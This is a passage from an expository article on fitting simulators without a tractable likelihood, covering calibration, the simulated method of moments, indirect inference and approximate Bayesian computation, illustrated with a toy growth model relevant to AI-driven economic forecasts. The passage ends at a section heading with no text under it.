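# Fitting forecasting simulators to data without a likelihood: methods, checks and the case of AI growth models

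## What it means to fit a simulator that has no usable likelihood

A simulator is a computer program that turns parameter values, and usually random draws, into artificial data. A parameter is a number that the modeller must supply before the program can run, such as the rate at which infected people recover in an epidemic model. Epidemiologists use simulators to project outbreaks, and economists use them to trace a policy's effects on thousands of simulated households and firms. Modellers can seldom measure every parameter directly, so they calibrate the simulator by comparing its output with the historical record and looking for parameter values that could have produced that record. A forecast is a run of the calibrated simulator past the end of the record, whether the subject is an epidemic, long-run economic growth, or an economy in which AI progress and research speed each other up.

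Most of classical statistics fits models to data through the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, as a function of the model's parameters. Many simulators offer no way to compute it. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes such simulators as able to generate synthetic observations for any parameter values but unable to evaluate how likely a given observation was. Statistical methods that require only the ability to run the simulator are called simulation-based inference.

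### A growth simulator with two parameters

A very small simulator is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Let y be the output of an economy, in units that make y equal to 1 in year 0. Each year the logarithm of output changes by

ln y(t+1) − ln y(t) = s · y(t)^B + noise

where the noise is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. (A change of 0.02 in the logarithm is growth of about 2 percent.) The parameter s sets the pace: it is the expected growth in year 0, when y to any power equals 1. B says how strongly growth rises with size. At B = 0 size makes no difference and the economy grows exponentially. At B = 0.5 an economy four times as large grows twice as fast, and a negative B makes growth slow down as the economy expands. With s = 0.01 and B = 0.5, a run without noise starts at 1 percent a year and reaches an output of about 4 in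 year 100, by which time it is growing at 2 percent.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values that expresses what the analyst believes before the data come in. Suppose that only two values of s are in play, 0.01 and 0.03, and that each has prior probability one half. Then the first year's figure arrives, and log output has risen by 0.03. If s is 0.03, that is exactly the expected change, and the normal density at that point is 19.9. If s is 0.01, the outcome lies one standard deviation above the expected change and the density is 12.1. These two numbers are the likelihoods. (A density is probability per unit of log output, so it can exceed 1. Only the ratio matters here.) Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

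p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / p(x)

Here θ stands for the parameters and x for the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameter values after seeing the data. The denominator, called the evidence, sums the numerator over all parameter values so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. In the example, the posterior probability of s = 0.03 is 19.9 / (19.9 + 12.1), or 0.62. One year of data changes the probability a little. Ten such years in a row, with B at zero, would put the odds at 148 to 1.

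Frequentist statistics, the main alternative to Bayesian inference, treats the true parameters as fixed and evaluates a procedure by how often it would capture them if the experiment were repeated many times. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) recommends the Bayesian framework when there are only one or a few observations and real prior knowledge, and the frequentist one when no defensible prior exists. Economic history fits neither case well. It provides only a single large observation, because it has happened once and each year depends on the one before, but people disagree a great deal about the prior.

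A prior that looks harmless can also build in strong assumptions. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, warn that a uniform prior is not really uninformed, because it depends on the scale on which the analyst writes the parameter. They add that a very broad prior wastes simulations on histories unlike anything in the data, while a very narrow one may exclude the true parameter values. In the growth simulator, for example, suppose s is uniform between 0 and 0.05 and B is uniform between 0 and 1. Without noise, and in continuous time, output becomes infinite in year 1/(sB), which is before year 100 for a little under half of the draws from this prior. An analyst with a century of unremarkable data would therefore have put almost half of her prior probability on histories that her data rule out.

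### How the likelihood slips out of reach

Suppose the record contains output for every year from 0 to 100. The likelihood of a pair (s, B) is then a product of 100 normal densities, one for each yearly change. Each density depends only on the output at the start of that year, which is on record. Finding the pair with the highest likelihood is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a laptop can solve in well under a second.

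Now delete everything except year 0 and year 100. The simulator is the same, but its likelihood has to account for every path that the economy could have taken between the two dates:

p(y(100) | y(0), s, B) = ∫ … ∫ [the same product of 100 normal densities] d ln y(1) … d ln y(99)

At B = 0 the integral is simple because the changes add up to a normal variable with mean 100·s and standard deviation 0.2. At any other B, the expected growth in each year depends on the previous year's unseen output through a curved function, and no formula exists. Jasra, Kamatani and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Non-Synchronously Observed Diffusions*, face the same integral with pairs of financial prices that markets record at different moments. Treating the whole century as one step is inaccurate. With s = 0.01 and B = 0.5, it holds growth at its starting value of 1 percent and predicts an output of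 2.7 instead of 4. *Comment* (2008), a response to a lecture by the statistician David Brillinger, notes that estimates based on such coarse steps usually fail to converge on the truth if the gaps between observations do not shrink. The remedy it describes is to add a fine grid of hidden values between the observations and average over them.

Averaging over every possible path is infeasible, since ten candidate values for each unseen year already make 10^99 paths. But each year depends only on the year before, so a program can carry a probability curve forward one year at a time. With 500 grid points, that takes about 25 million multiplications, which is easy for a computer. The two-parameter simulator therefore has an exact answer to check approximations against. The method becomes impractical when the hidden state is larger. If the simulator had ten regional economies that influenced one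 another, the same grid would need about 10^27 points.

Random sampling goes further by simulating many paths up to year 99 and averaging the density with which each would step to the recorded final value. If the recorded output is 4 and the trial setting is s = 0.01 and B = 0.5, about one path in twenty gets close enough to contribute much to the average. Particle filters improve on this by discarding poor paths and copying good ones along the way, but they need intermediate observations to distinguish the two. Jasra and colleagues report that with widely spaced observations, the variance of the estimated likelihood grows exponentially as the time step shrinks. They address this by steering the simulated paths towards the next observation and correcting the weights for the steering, which requires access to the simulator's equations.

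Agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and add up what they do, have the same problem more severely. In *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission*, Ju, Heng and Jacob (2021) study N people who are each either susceptible or infected, while the data contain only a count of reported cases. The hidden population has 2^N possible configurations at every time step, or about 10^301 for 1,000 people. If the people are interchangeable and all contacts are equally likely, the model only needs to track the number infected, which has 1,001 possible values, and the likelihood becomes tractable. This simplification fails when people have individual risk factors or a network of contacts, which are usually the reason for building an agent-based model. For a single moment in time, Ju and colleagues still find an exact recursion whose computing time grows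 only with the square of N. Over many time steps, they need specially designed particle filters.

*The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) describes the general case. A simulator takes parameters, draws a series of hidden variables and produces data. Its likelihood is an integral over every possible run of the program, and in particle physics a single run can involve billions of hidden variables. Such a likelihood exists but is intractable, meaning that nobody can compute it in practice. Cranmer and colleagues think the field's older name, "likelihood-free inference", is a bit of a misnomer, because people who do it are typically trying to estimate the likelihood they cannot compute. How intractable a likelihood is depends on the data as well as the model, as the missing 99 years show.

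### Three activities that share the name calibration

Calibration can mean setting parameters by judgment, finding one best-fitting setting, or finding a distribution over settings. *Large Population Models* (2025) defines it as identifying parameters "or a distribution over parameters", which covers the last two. These two can lead to very different forecasts. For example, a record might contain only two numbers, an output of 1 in year 0 and 4 in year 100.

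An analyst working by judgment might take B = 0.5 from theory or other studies, then solve for the value of s, 0.01, that makes a noise-free run end at 4. Calibration in economics has often meant something close to this. *Calibration* (Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley, 2001) describes the practice as a deterministic calculation of values consistent with the data, in contrast to econometric estimation. In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* (1996), Hansen and Heckman doubted that studies of households and firms could readily supply the numbers needed for models of whole economies. They wanted modellers to report parameter uncertainty and sensitivity to the model's specification routinely.

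Searching for a best fit means varying both parameters to minimise the gap between simulated and recorded output. Here the best fit is not unique, because B = 0 with s = 0.0139 also ends at 4, and for every B in between, some value of s does too. An optimiser returns whichever of these pairs it happens to reach. In *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) regard it as a major drawback of optimisation in general that it gives a point estimate with no measure of the uncertainty around it.

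A Bayesian fit keeps all the pairs and weights them. To keep the arithmetic short, this example allows only the two settings already named, with equal prior probability. The likelihood of ending at 4 is 2.0 for the exponential economy and 1.3 for the accelerating one, because acceleration magnifies early shocks and so spreads the final outcomes more widely. The posterior is therefore about 60 to 40 in favour of the exponential economy. If both are run forward without noise, by year 150 the exponential economy has an output of 8 and the accelerating one about 16. The judgment method would have given only the 16, and the optimiser only one of the two numbers.

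In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan argue for the Bayesian version over what they call ad hoc fitting, in which the modeller tunes the inputs once and then predicts as if their values were certain. Their method carries the remaining uncertainty about the parameters into the prediction. It also tries to correct for the error that remains even at the best-fitting values, which careful choice of s and B cannot remove.

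### The order of work

The modeller first chooses whether to match the full record or a few summary statistics, which are numbers such as average growth that stand in for the data. Deistler and colleagues want summaries that retain as much information about the parameters as possible, though they note that practitioners also use them to leave out features the model can't reproduce. In the growth simulator, total growth over the century provides little information about B, but separate figures for the first and last fifty years provide more.

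The first step in choosing a method is to check whether an ordinary likelihood method will do. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) points out that one can try to work out a simulator's likelihood from its internals. If that succeeds, the standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through parameter space that uses the likelihood to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) states that using the likelihood directly typically takes less computation for comparable accuracy. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) agrees that this was the reason to prefer likelihood methods in the past, but gives a newer reason to simulate anyway, which is that a trained neural network can analyse further data sets with almost no extra computation. Dax and colleagues also report that researchers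 now use simulation-based methods for this purpose even where a likelihood is available. The advantage is smaller for someone fitting a single economic history, unless she also tests her procedure on hundreds of artificial histories, as she should.

Several families of methods are available when the likelihood cannot be computed. The method of simulated moments chooses the parameters whose simulated averages, variances and similar quantities come closest to the observed ones. Indirect inference fits a simple auxiliary model to the real and the simulated data and matches the two sets of estimates. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) keeps the parameter draws whose simulated data lie close to the observed data. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to output the posterior directly. An emulator, a fast statistical approximation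 of a slow simulator, can replace it when a method needs more runs than are feasible. Cranmer and colleagues hold that no single method suits every problem, because simulators differ so much in their hidden variables and output.

Then the analyst tests the fit. She draws parameters from the posterior, runs the simulator and compares the results with the record. She also fits artificial data whose true parameters she knows. She is looking partly for misspecification, which means that no parameter setting makes the simulator a correct description of the real process. Deistler and colleagues warn that when data fall outside the simulator's range, neural methods can behave erratically and return a posterior that reflects nothing real, instead of a very wide one.

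Even when a fit passes these tests, the data may have constrained the parameters very little. A first way to check is to compare the posterior with the prior. If the distribution for B looks the same after the fit as before it, the forecast depends on the prior for B. It is worth running the simulator into the future only after this check. Each run takes a new draw from the posterior and new random shocks, so the spread of the results includes both uncertainty about the parameters and chance. It does not include the possibility that the equation stops holding after the last observation, unless the analyst adds a term for model error, as Kennedy and O'Hagan do.

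## Matching moments and auxiliary models, the economists' methods

Economists have fitted simulators without a usable likelihood since the 1980s, mostly by matching moments. Moments are summary statistics, such as mean growth or the correlation between one year's growth and the next. The two main methods, simulated moments and indirect inference, give best-fitting parameter values with standard errors, and neither requires a prior.

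### Matching two growth rates

Suppose that the record for the growth simulator has three entries: output was 1 in year 0, 1.78 in year 50 and 4 in year 100. The analyst computes two moments from them, average growth in the first half-century (1.15 percent a year, measured in logarithms) and in the second (1.62 percent). She picks trial values of s and B, runs the simulator through the century H times with different shocks, and averages the two growth rates over the runs. Subtracting these averages from the recorded rates gives a vector of gaps, g(θ). The estimate is the setting θ that minimises

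Q(θ) = g(θ)ᵀ W g(θ)

The weighting matrix W sets how much each gap counts. If W is zero off its diagonal, Q is a weighted sum of squared gaps. Duffie and Singleton (1993), in *Simulated Moments Estimation of Markov Models of Asset Prices*, show that the most precise estimates come from making W the inverse of the moments' variance matrix. A noisy moment then counts for less, and two closely correlated moments do not count twice. In the example, yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so a fifty-year average has a standard deviation of 2/√50, or 0.28, and a variance of 0.08. The diagonal entries of W are therefore 1/0.08 = 12.5. (This is exact at B = 0. At other values, early shocks also affect later growth.)

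With B fixed at 0, the analyst's best fit sets s to the overall average of 1.385 percent, which leaves gaps of −0.235 and +0.235 percentage points. Q is then 12.5 × (0.235² + 0.235²), or 1.38. If she lets B vary too, s = 0.01 and B = 0.5 reduce Q to about zero.

The random draws should stay the same from one trial setting to the next, because otherwise Q changes even when the parameters do not, and the search responds to noise. In simulators where people make either-or choices, a small change in a parameter may alter nobody's choice. Q then has flat stretches separated by jumps, and search methods that follow its slope get stuck. *Generalized Indirect Inference for Discrete Choice Models* deals with this by smoothing the simulated choices.

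### Simulation error and the test of fit

Simulated moments have sampling error of their own. If the recorded moments have variance V and the simulated sample is H times as long as the record, the simulated moments have variance V/H, and the gap between the two has variance V(1 + 1/H). Duffie and Singleton prove that the same factor carries over to the parameter estimates. With the best weights, their covariance matrix is approximately

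(1 + 1/H) · (Dᵀ V⁻¹ D)⁻¹

where D holds the derivatives of the expected moments with respect to the parameters. A simulation no longer than the record doubles the variance and so makes standard errors 41 percent larger. At H = 10 they are only 5 percent larger.

The factor goes back to *A Method of Simulated Moments for Estimation of Discrete Response Models* (McFadden, 1989), which models how people choose among several alternatives. The probability of each choice was an integral that was usually impractical to compute for more than four alternatives. Economists had already tried putting simulated probabilities into a likelihood, but this took many draws because a likelihood uses the logarithm of each probability, so the simulation errors do not cancel. In a moment condition, the errors enter linearly and average out over the people in the sample. McFadden calculated in a 1987 working paper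 that one draw per person gives half the efficiency of the exact method, and nine draws give 90 percent. In *Simulation and the Asymptotics of Optimization Estimators*, Pakes and Pollard (1989) gave a general proof that also covers criteria with jumps. They caution that their technique relies heavily on independent observations, which makes it unsuitable for many time series.

When there are more moments than parameters, the simulator may be unable to match them all, so its fit can be tested. Lee and Ingram (1991), in *Simulation estimation of time-series models*, derived a chi-square test of fit for time series. If the simulator is correct and W is the inverse variance matrix, the minimised Q divided by (1 + 1/H) follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of moments minus the number of parameters. The constant-growth model has two moments and one parameter,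 which leaves one degree of freedom. With H = 10, the statistic is 1.38/1.1, or about 1.3, well below the 3.84 needed to reject at the 5 percent level. The test therefore does not reject constant growth, even though the recorded economy grew 40 percent faster in its second half-century than in its first. If B is also free, the two parameters fit the two moments exactly, so the fit can no longer be tested.

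### Matching the coefficients of a wrong model

The method in *Indirect Inference* (Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault, 1993) requires only that the analyst can simulate the model. She chooses an auxiliary model that is easy to estimate, such as a regression of this year's growth on last year's, and fits it to both the observed data and the simulated data. She then adjusts the simulator's parameters until the two sets of coefficients agree, using the same kind of weighted squared gap as before. Smith (2018), in *Indirect Inference*, points out that the auxiliary model need not describe the data correctly. If it does, the method is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

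A standard textbook process shows how this works and how it can fail. In a first-order moving average, each observation is a fresh shock plus c times the previous shock:

x(n) = u(n) + c · u(n−1)

Suppose the analyst doesn't know how to estimate c directly. As her auxiliary model, she regresses each observation on the one before it. This is the wrong model for such data, but in a long sample its slope converges to the first autocorrelation, which is c/(1 + c²). If the slope in the observed data is 0.4, she looks for a value of c that produces the same slope in simulated data. Both c = 0.5 and c = 2 do so, since 0.5/1.25 and 2/5 both equal 0.4, so she can't choose between them from the slope alone.

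More data of the same kind will not show which value of c is right, and adding the variance as a second moment helps only if the analyst knows the size of the shocks. A process with c = 0.5 and shocks of standard deviation 1 has variance 1.25, and so does one with c = 2 and shocks of standard deviation 0.5. When the shocks are normal, the two processes have identical distributions, so even the exact likelihood cannot distinguish them. Econometricians usually take the value below 1 by convention, because they can recover the shocks from past observations only when c is below 1. If the shocks are skewed, the two distributions differ. With a skewness of 1, the average of x(n)² · x(n−1) is 0.25 in the first process and 0.5 in the second, so adding this moment lets the analyst tell them apart.

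A parameter can also have a unique best value that the data hardly constrain. With 400 observations, the typical error in the autocorrelation is about 0.04. If c is really 0.5, an error of that size moves the estimate to 0.43 or 0.60. If c is really 0.9, the true autocorrelation is 0.497, and a measured value 0.04 too low gives an estimate of 0.65. A measured value 0.04 too high is above 0.5, which no value of c can produce, so the best fit is c = 1. The derivative of the autocorrelation with respect to c shrinks from 0.48 at c = 0.5 to 0.06 at c = 0.9 and zero at c = 1. Ghysels, Khalaf and Vodounou (2003) compared several estimators of this process and found that a version of indirect inference performed best near the boundary at 1.

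Econometricians call this weak identification, and it is common in large models. Canova and Sala (2009), in *Back to Square One*, studied dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which forward-looking households and firms respond to random shocks and their plans must be mutually consistent. Macroeconomists often fit these models by matching impulse responses, the paths that output, inflation and other variables follow after a shock. Canova and Sala found that weak identification was widespread and that different parameter values sometimes implied exactly the same responses. They traced these problems mainly to the step from the model's parameters to the coefficients of its solution. If two settings lead to nearly the same solution, no choice of moments will distinguish them well. In other cases the choice of criterion matters, as it did with the skewed shocks. Duffie and Singleton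 suggest calculating D numerically at various settings to check whether it is nearly rank-deficient, meaning that some combination of parameter changes barely moves the moments.

### Results in macroeconomics and finance

Ruge-Murcia (2012), in *Estimating nonlinear DSGE models by the simulated method of moments*, tested the method on artificial data from small economies whose true parameters he knew. The 2010 working-paper version describes the basic economy. People choose how much to consume, save and work while productivity fluctuates, and their satisfaction depends partly on how much they consumed in the previous period. The estimates were accurate even when the simulated series was only five times as long as the sample. One estimation took between 30 seconds and 95 seconds on average, depending on whether the simulated series was five or twenty times as long. The textbook standard errors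 tended to be too large, which makes tests cautious. (Anyone who uses the working paper for the test of fit should note that it multiplies by 1 + 1/H where Duffie and Singleton's variance formula requires division.)

These results come from favourable conditions, with stationary data generated by the fitted model itself. Even then, large-sample theory can be a poor guide to choosing an estimator. Smith (1993), in *Estimating nonlinear time-series models using simulated vector autoregressions*, compared two simulation estimators. In his application, the theoretically less efficient one had the smaller mean squared error in samples of the length usual in macroeconomics, and he used it to fit a business-cycle model to US data.

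Ruge-Murcia (2018), in *Indirect Inference Estimation of Nonlinear Dynamic General Equilibrium Models*, later used indirect inference to study how investors respond to the risk of unusually bad shocks. A linear auxiliary model is useless here because its responses to negative and positive shocks are mirror images, so the paper matched the impulse responses of a nonlinear one. In the fitted economy, bad productivity shocks had larger effects than good ones, and the risk of skewed shocks accounted for about a quarter of the equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets.

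Agent-based models of financial markets can be fitted to richer data. Franke and Westerhoff (2011), in *Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics*, fitted seven variants of a small market model to 6,866 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, from 1980 to 2007. The model's traders switch between betting that prices will return to their fundamental value and extrapolating recent trends. Demand from each strategy has its own level of random noise, so the market's volatility changes as traders switch. Franke and Westerhoff matched nine moments. One was the correlation between successive returns, which should be near zero. The other eight were the average size of price movements, the frequency of extreme ones, and the correlation between their sizes at six lags from 1 to 100 days.

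To build W, they cut the returns into blocks, drew blocks at random with replacement to make 5,000 artificial records, and measured how the nine moments varied across them. They used blocks of 250 days for some moments and 750 days for others, because shorter blocks broke up the long-lasting correlations. Each simulation was ten times as long as the real record. They searched with an algorithm that uses no derivatives and restarted it several times to avoid settling in a local minimum.

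The best variant combined herding, a built-in preference for one strategy, and a growing fear of collapse as prices moved away from fundamentals. A bootstrap test failed to reject about a third of its simulation runs. In more than 25 percent of runs, all nine moments fell inside their empirical confidence intervals. That is a good score, because even the true model would pass in only about one run in five on average, given nine independent moments, 95 percent intervals and runs as long as the empirical record. The true model would often fail because the record is itself a random draw. The actual moments are correlated, which raises the passing rate somewhat.

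### A single accelerating history

McFadden's sample could grow by adding more people, but a single economy provides more data only through a longer record, so the theory needs averages over time to converge. Duffie and Singleton assume geometric ergodicity, which means that the simulated process converges quickly to the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. One sufficient condition is, roughly, that the process moves back towards a central region whenever it gets far from it. An accelerating economy instead moves away faster as it grows.

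Duffie and Singleton allow the method to be used on series with trends if the analyst can restate the whole model in trend-free variables. The growth simulator meets this condition at B = 0, because log output rises but its yearly change always has the same distribution. At B = 0.5 the yearly change has a trend too. Subtracting s · y(t)^B from that change would leave only noise, but this requires annual output figures, and an analyst who had those could use least squares. Removing a fitted trend from the data first, as macroeconomists often do, would remove the acceleration that the analyst wants to explain.

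The theory also requires the effects of past shocks to fade, but with s = 0.01 and B = 0.5, the effect of a shock that raises log output by 0.02 in the first year grows to about 0.04 by year 100. The usual standard errors describe the limit of an infinitely long record, whereas at this setting, without noise and in continuous time, output becomes infinite in year 200. The block bootstrap fails too, because if Franke and Westerhoff's procedure reshuffled the decades of an accelerating history, fast decades would land next to slow ones and the acceleration would disappear.

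The analyst can still minimise Q if she averages over many separate simulated centuries, all starting in year 0, rather than over one very long run. She can also replace the standard errors and the chi-square table with further simulation. At B = 0 and s = 0.0139, for example, growth is faster in the second half than in the first by at least the recorded 0.47 points in about 12 percent of simulated centuries. This comparison is valid for a record of any length if the simulator is right, and it gives her no reason to reject constant growth.

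Raising H reduces the simulation error, but it adds no information about B and leaves the uncertainty due to the shocks unchanged. The shocks alone give the difference between the two halves a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the recorded difference had been 0.4 points larger, the estimate of B would have been close to 1, and if it had been 0.4 points smaller, the estimate would have been close to 0.

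An analyst in this position can bring in outside evidence without a full Bayesian analysis. Ruge-Murcia does this in a working paper by treating prior beliefs as additional moments, which adds a penalty to Q that grows as the parameters move away from their expected values. Suppose the analyst expects B to be 0, give or take 0.25, and still requires total growth to match. The estimate of B then drops from 0.5 to about 0.13. The prior mostly determines this estimate because it is roughly three times as precise as the century of data.

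### Choosing the moments

Every simulator leaves things out, and fitting one to the whole record can distort its parameters to make up for the omissions. For instance, economies often grow quickly just after a slump, when output is low, but the growth simulator has no recoveries in it. In a fit to annual data, this pattern would therefore count as evidence that growth falls with size, and would push B down. Recoveries hardly affect half-century averages, so an analyst who wants to forecast the next fifty years has good reason to match those averages and ignore the annual movements. Ruge-Murcia likewise had good reason to match asymmetric responses, because his question was about asymmetric risk.

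The objection is that whoever chooses the moments can also choose the answer. Franke and Westerhoff acknowledge that they left out skewness because their models have no mechanism that could produce the negative skew of stock returns. A good score on the nine remaining moments doesn't reflect this failing.

Even choices that seem harmless can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose the record also has output for years 25 and 75, and that growth in the four quarter-centuries was 1.40, 0.90, 1.70 and 1.54 percent. The two half-century averages are the same as before. Three analysts fit s and B to this record. The first two match total growth and acceleration, but one measures acceleration as growth in the second half minus growth in the first half, and the other as growth in the last quarter minus growth in the first quarter. The third matches all four rates with equal weights. The last column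 of the table shows how well each fit matches all four rates.

| Moments matched | B | Output in year 150 | Q over all four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth; second half minus first half | 0.5 | 16 | 2.1 |
| Total growth; last quarter minus first quarter | 0.1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| All four quarters | 0.27 | 10 | 1.7 |

All three fits are acceptable, because with four moments and two parameters the test would reject only a minimum above 6.0. Duffie and Singleton recommend checking how the estimates change with the choice of moments, and here the check would reveal uncertainty that does not show in any single fit. Stating the moments before fitting guards against picking them for their result, but these analysts would still not have known which row to believe.

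Another response is to let an algorithm select the statistics. Carrella, Bailey and Madsen (2020) run the simulator at many parameter settings and compute a large pool of statistics from each run. They then fit a penalised regression that predicts the parameters from the statistics and shrinks the weights on those that do not help. Applying this regression to the same statistics computed from the real data gives the estimates. Neural posterior estimation can go further and train a network to construct the statistics from raw data. Learned statistics remove much of the modeller's freedom to pick a convenient answer, but they are informative only on the assumption that the simulator is right. A regression trained on annual output from the growth simulator would give weight to year-to-year movements, so each recovery from a slump in a real record would affect its estimate of B.

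## Keeping the parameter draws that reproduce the data: approximate Bayesian computation

Simulated moments and indirect inference return a single best-fitting parameter setting. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) also compares simulated summaries with recorded ones but keeps every setting that comes close enough, so it produces a sample from a posterior distribution. Its basic version, rejection ABC, works as follows:

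1. Draw a parameter setting from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once at that setting.
3. Compute the summary statistics of the simulated data.
4. Keep the setting if the distance between the simulated and the recorded summaries is at most e, the tolerance. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until enough settings have been kept, say 1,000.

Step 4 replaces calculating the likelihood. If the data are discrete and e is zero, the probability of keeping a setting is the probability that the simulator reproduces the data under that setting. This is the setting's likelihood, so the kept settings are exact draws from the posterior. Continuous data never match exactly, so e must be positive. *Component-wise approximate Bayesian computation via Gibbs-like steps* (2019) notes that analysts usually run a fixed number of simulations and keep a small fraction closest to the data, which sets e indirectly.

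When the tolerance e is positive, the accepted draws come from an average of the posteriors for all data sets within e of the real one, rather than from the posterior for the real data alone. Each posterior is weighted by how often the simulator produces that data set under the prior. Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, show this with a model of microscopic particles in steel, where the data are the 112 particles visible in a slice. Of 5 million draws from the prior, about 25,000, or 0.5 percent, reproduced the count exactly. Accepting any count within 10 of 112 raised the acceptance rate to 10.5 percent, and accepting any within 20 raised it to 20.5 percent, but the estimated posterior became visibly too wide.

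Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, interprets the accepted draws as exact posterior draws for a slightly different model, in which the real data equal the simulator's output plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere within the tolerance. Economic historians' estimates of economic output contain errors, so a tolerance of about the size of those errors is defensible as part of the model.

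### Origins in population genetics

*Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to 1984, when Donald Rubin described the rejection scheme as a thought experiment and Peter Diggle and Richard Gratton approximated intractable likelihoods by running simulations over a grid of parameter values. Population geneticists then turned it into a practical method. Their simulators generate random family trees for a sample of DNA, while computing an exact likelihood would require summing over every possible tree.

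*Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data* (Tavaré, Balding and colleagues, 1997) estimated how long ago the members of a sample last shared an ancestor. It reduced the DNA to a single summary, the number of sites at which the sequences differ. The method still used a formula for the likelihood of that summary and accepted each draw with probability proportional to that likelihood, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation in Evolution and Ecology* (Beaumont, 2010) explains. In 1999 Jonathan Pritchard and colleagues did without the formula. They reduced as many as 445 Y chromosomes to three measures of genetic diversity, simulated those measures, and kept a draw only if all three came close to the real values. *Approximate Bayesian computation in population genetics* (Beaumont, Zhang and Balding, 2002) gave the method its name and introduced the first major improvement, a regression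 correction.

### The price of a tolerance

The effect of e can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose there is one observation, equal to the unknown parameter plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. The true posterior then has a standard deviation of 1 as well. Under rejection ABC, the simulated observations that pass are spread evenly over the interval from −e to +e around the real one, and such a spread has variance e²/3. The noise adds its own variance of 1, so

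posterior variance = 1 + e²/3

A tolerance of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.15, and a tolerance of 3 gives 2, twice the correct value. As the tolerance grows further, ABC accepts every draw and returns the prior.

The tolerance therefore only has to be small compared with the noise in the summary. In the growth simulator, that noise is 0.28 percentage points for a half-century growth rate. Accepting rates within 0.1 points of the record gives e = 0.35 in the formula, which makes the spread only about 2 percent too wide.

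### The price of many summaries

Each additional summary is another condition a draw has to meet. Beaumont gives the example of independent summaries that each fall within tolerance one time in ten. With d summaries, getting 1,000 accepted draws takes 10^(3+d) runs, which is 100,000 runs for two summaries and 10^13 for ten. At a millisecond per run, that is under two minutes for two summaries and more than 300 years for ten.

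Loosening the tolerance e reduces the number of simulator runs needed but makes the results less accurate. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010) show in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* that if the analyst chooses e optimally for N runs, the extra squared error due to ABC shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of summaries. Cutting that error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many runs with two summaries, and about 3,200 times as many with ten.

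The growth simulator example uses the earlier uniform priors (s from 0 to 0.05, B from 0 to 1) and the record of 1, 1.78 and 4 in years 0, 50 and 100. About 2.2 percent of prior draws give average growth over the century within 0.1 percentage points of the record, so getting 1,000 accepted draws takes about 46,000 runs. If average growth in each half-century must match to within 0.1 percentage points, the acceptance rate drops to about 0.35 percent and the same number of accepted draws takes about 290,000 runs, which still requires little computing time for such a small program.

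### Choosing the summaries

A summary is sufficient if it leads to the same posterior as the full data. When B is fixed at 0, the yearly changes in log output are independent normal draws with mean s, and total growth is sufficient for s. Knowing the order of good and bad years would add no information about s. Once B is free, total growth is no longer sufficient, because it cannot distinguish between the many pairs of s and B whose runs end at 4.

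ABC with total growth as its only summary therefore accepts values of B from the whole range. Two-thirds of them lie below 0.5 because the prior is flat in s, so the skew is not even weak evidence against acceleration. At B = 1, a change in s moves the final log output four times as much as at B = 0, so only a quarter as many draws of s land within the tolerance. If the prior were flat in expected total growth instead, the accepted values of B would be spread almost evenly.

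The two half-century rates carry only a little information about B. The prior for B has a standard deviation of 0.29. The ABC posterior's standard deviation is 0.28 using total growth alone and about 0.25 using both half-century rates. A better algorithm would not narrow the posterior further, because the shocks limit how precisely B can be estimated, as they did for simulated moments.

For most simulators the only sufficient summary is the entire record, which is far too long to match closely. Sisson and colleagues show this with 1,000 observations from a skewed four-parameter distribution. They ran 100,000 simulations and kept the closest 0.5 percent. When they compared all 1,000 values, the accepted draws were far from the true parameters. When they instead compared four summaries built from the data's octiles (the values that cut the sorted data into eighths), the accepted draws centred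 on the true values. The four summaries lose some information, but they gave better estimates because the simulations could match them closely.

Adding summaries can also bias a fit. In another of their examples, the data are five counts, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the model is a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are equal. The sample mean, 1, is sufficient. The sample variance is 5, so the data fit a Poisson distribution poorly. With a tolerance of zero, adding the standard deviation as a second summary changes nothing. With a tolerance of 0.3, it raises the estimate, because ABC can now accept draws that match the mean less well if they match the spread better.

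Fearnhead and Prangle ask which summaries give the most accurate point estimates. They prove that, for squared error and a small tolerance, the ideal summaries are the posterior means of the parameters, one per parameter. Nobody knows these before the fit, so they estimate them:

1. Run a rough ABC fit to find the region of plausible parameter values. (This step is optional if the prior is already informative.)
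2. Simulate many pairs of parameters and data from that region.
3. Regress each parameter on a large set of features of the simulated data.
4. Run ABC with the regression's predictions as the summaries.

Carrella and colleagues stop after the regression and take its prediction as the estimate. Feeding that prediction into ABC also gives a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Fearnhead and Prangle also show that, as the tolerance shrinks, the average of the accepted draws is at least as accurate as any other estimate from the same summaries. *Learning Summary Statistic for Approximate Bayesian Computation via Deep Neural Network* (2015) uses a neural network for the regression step.

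### Getting more out of the runs

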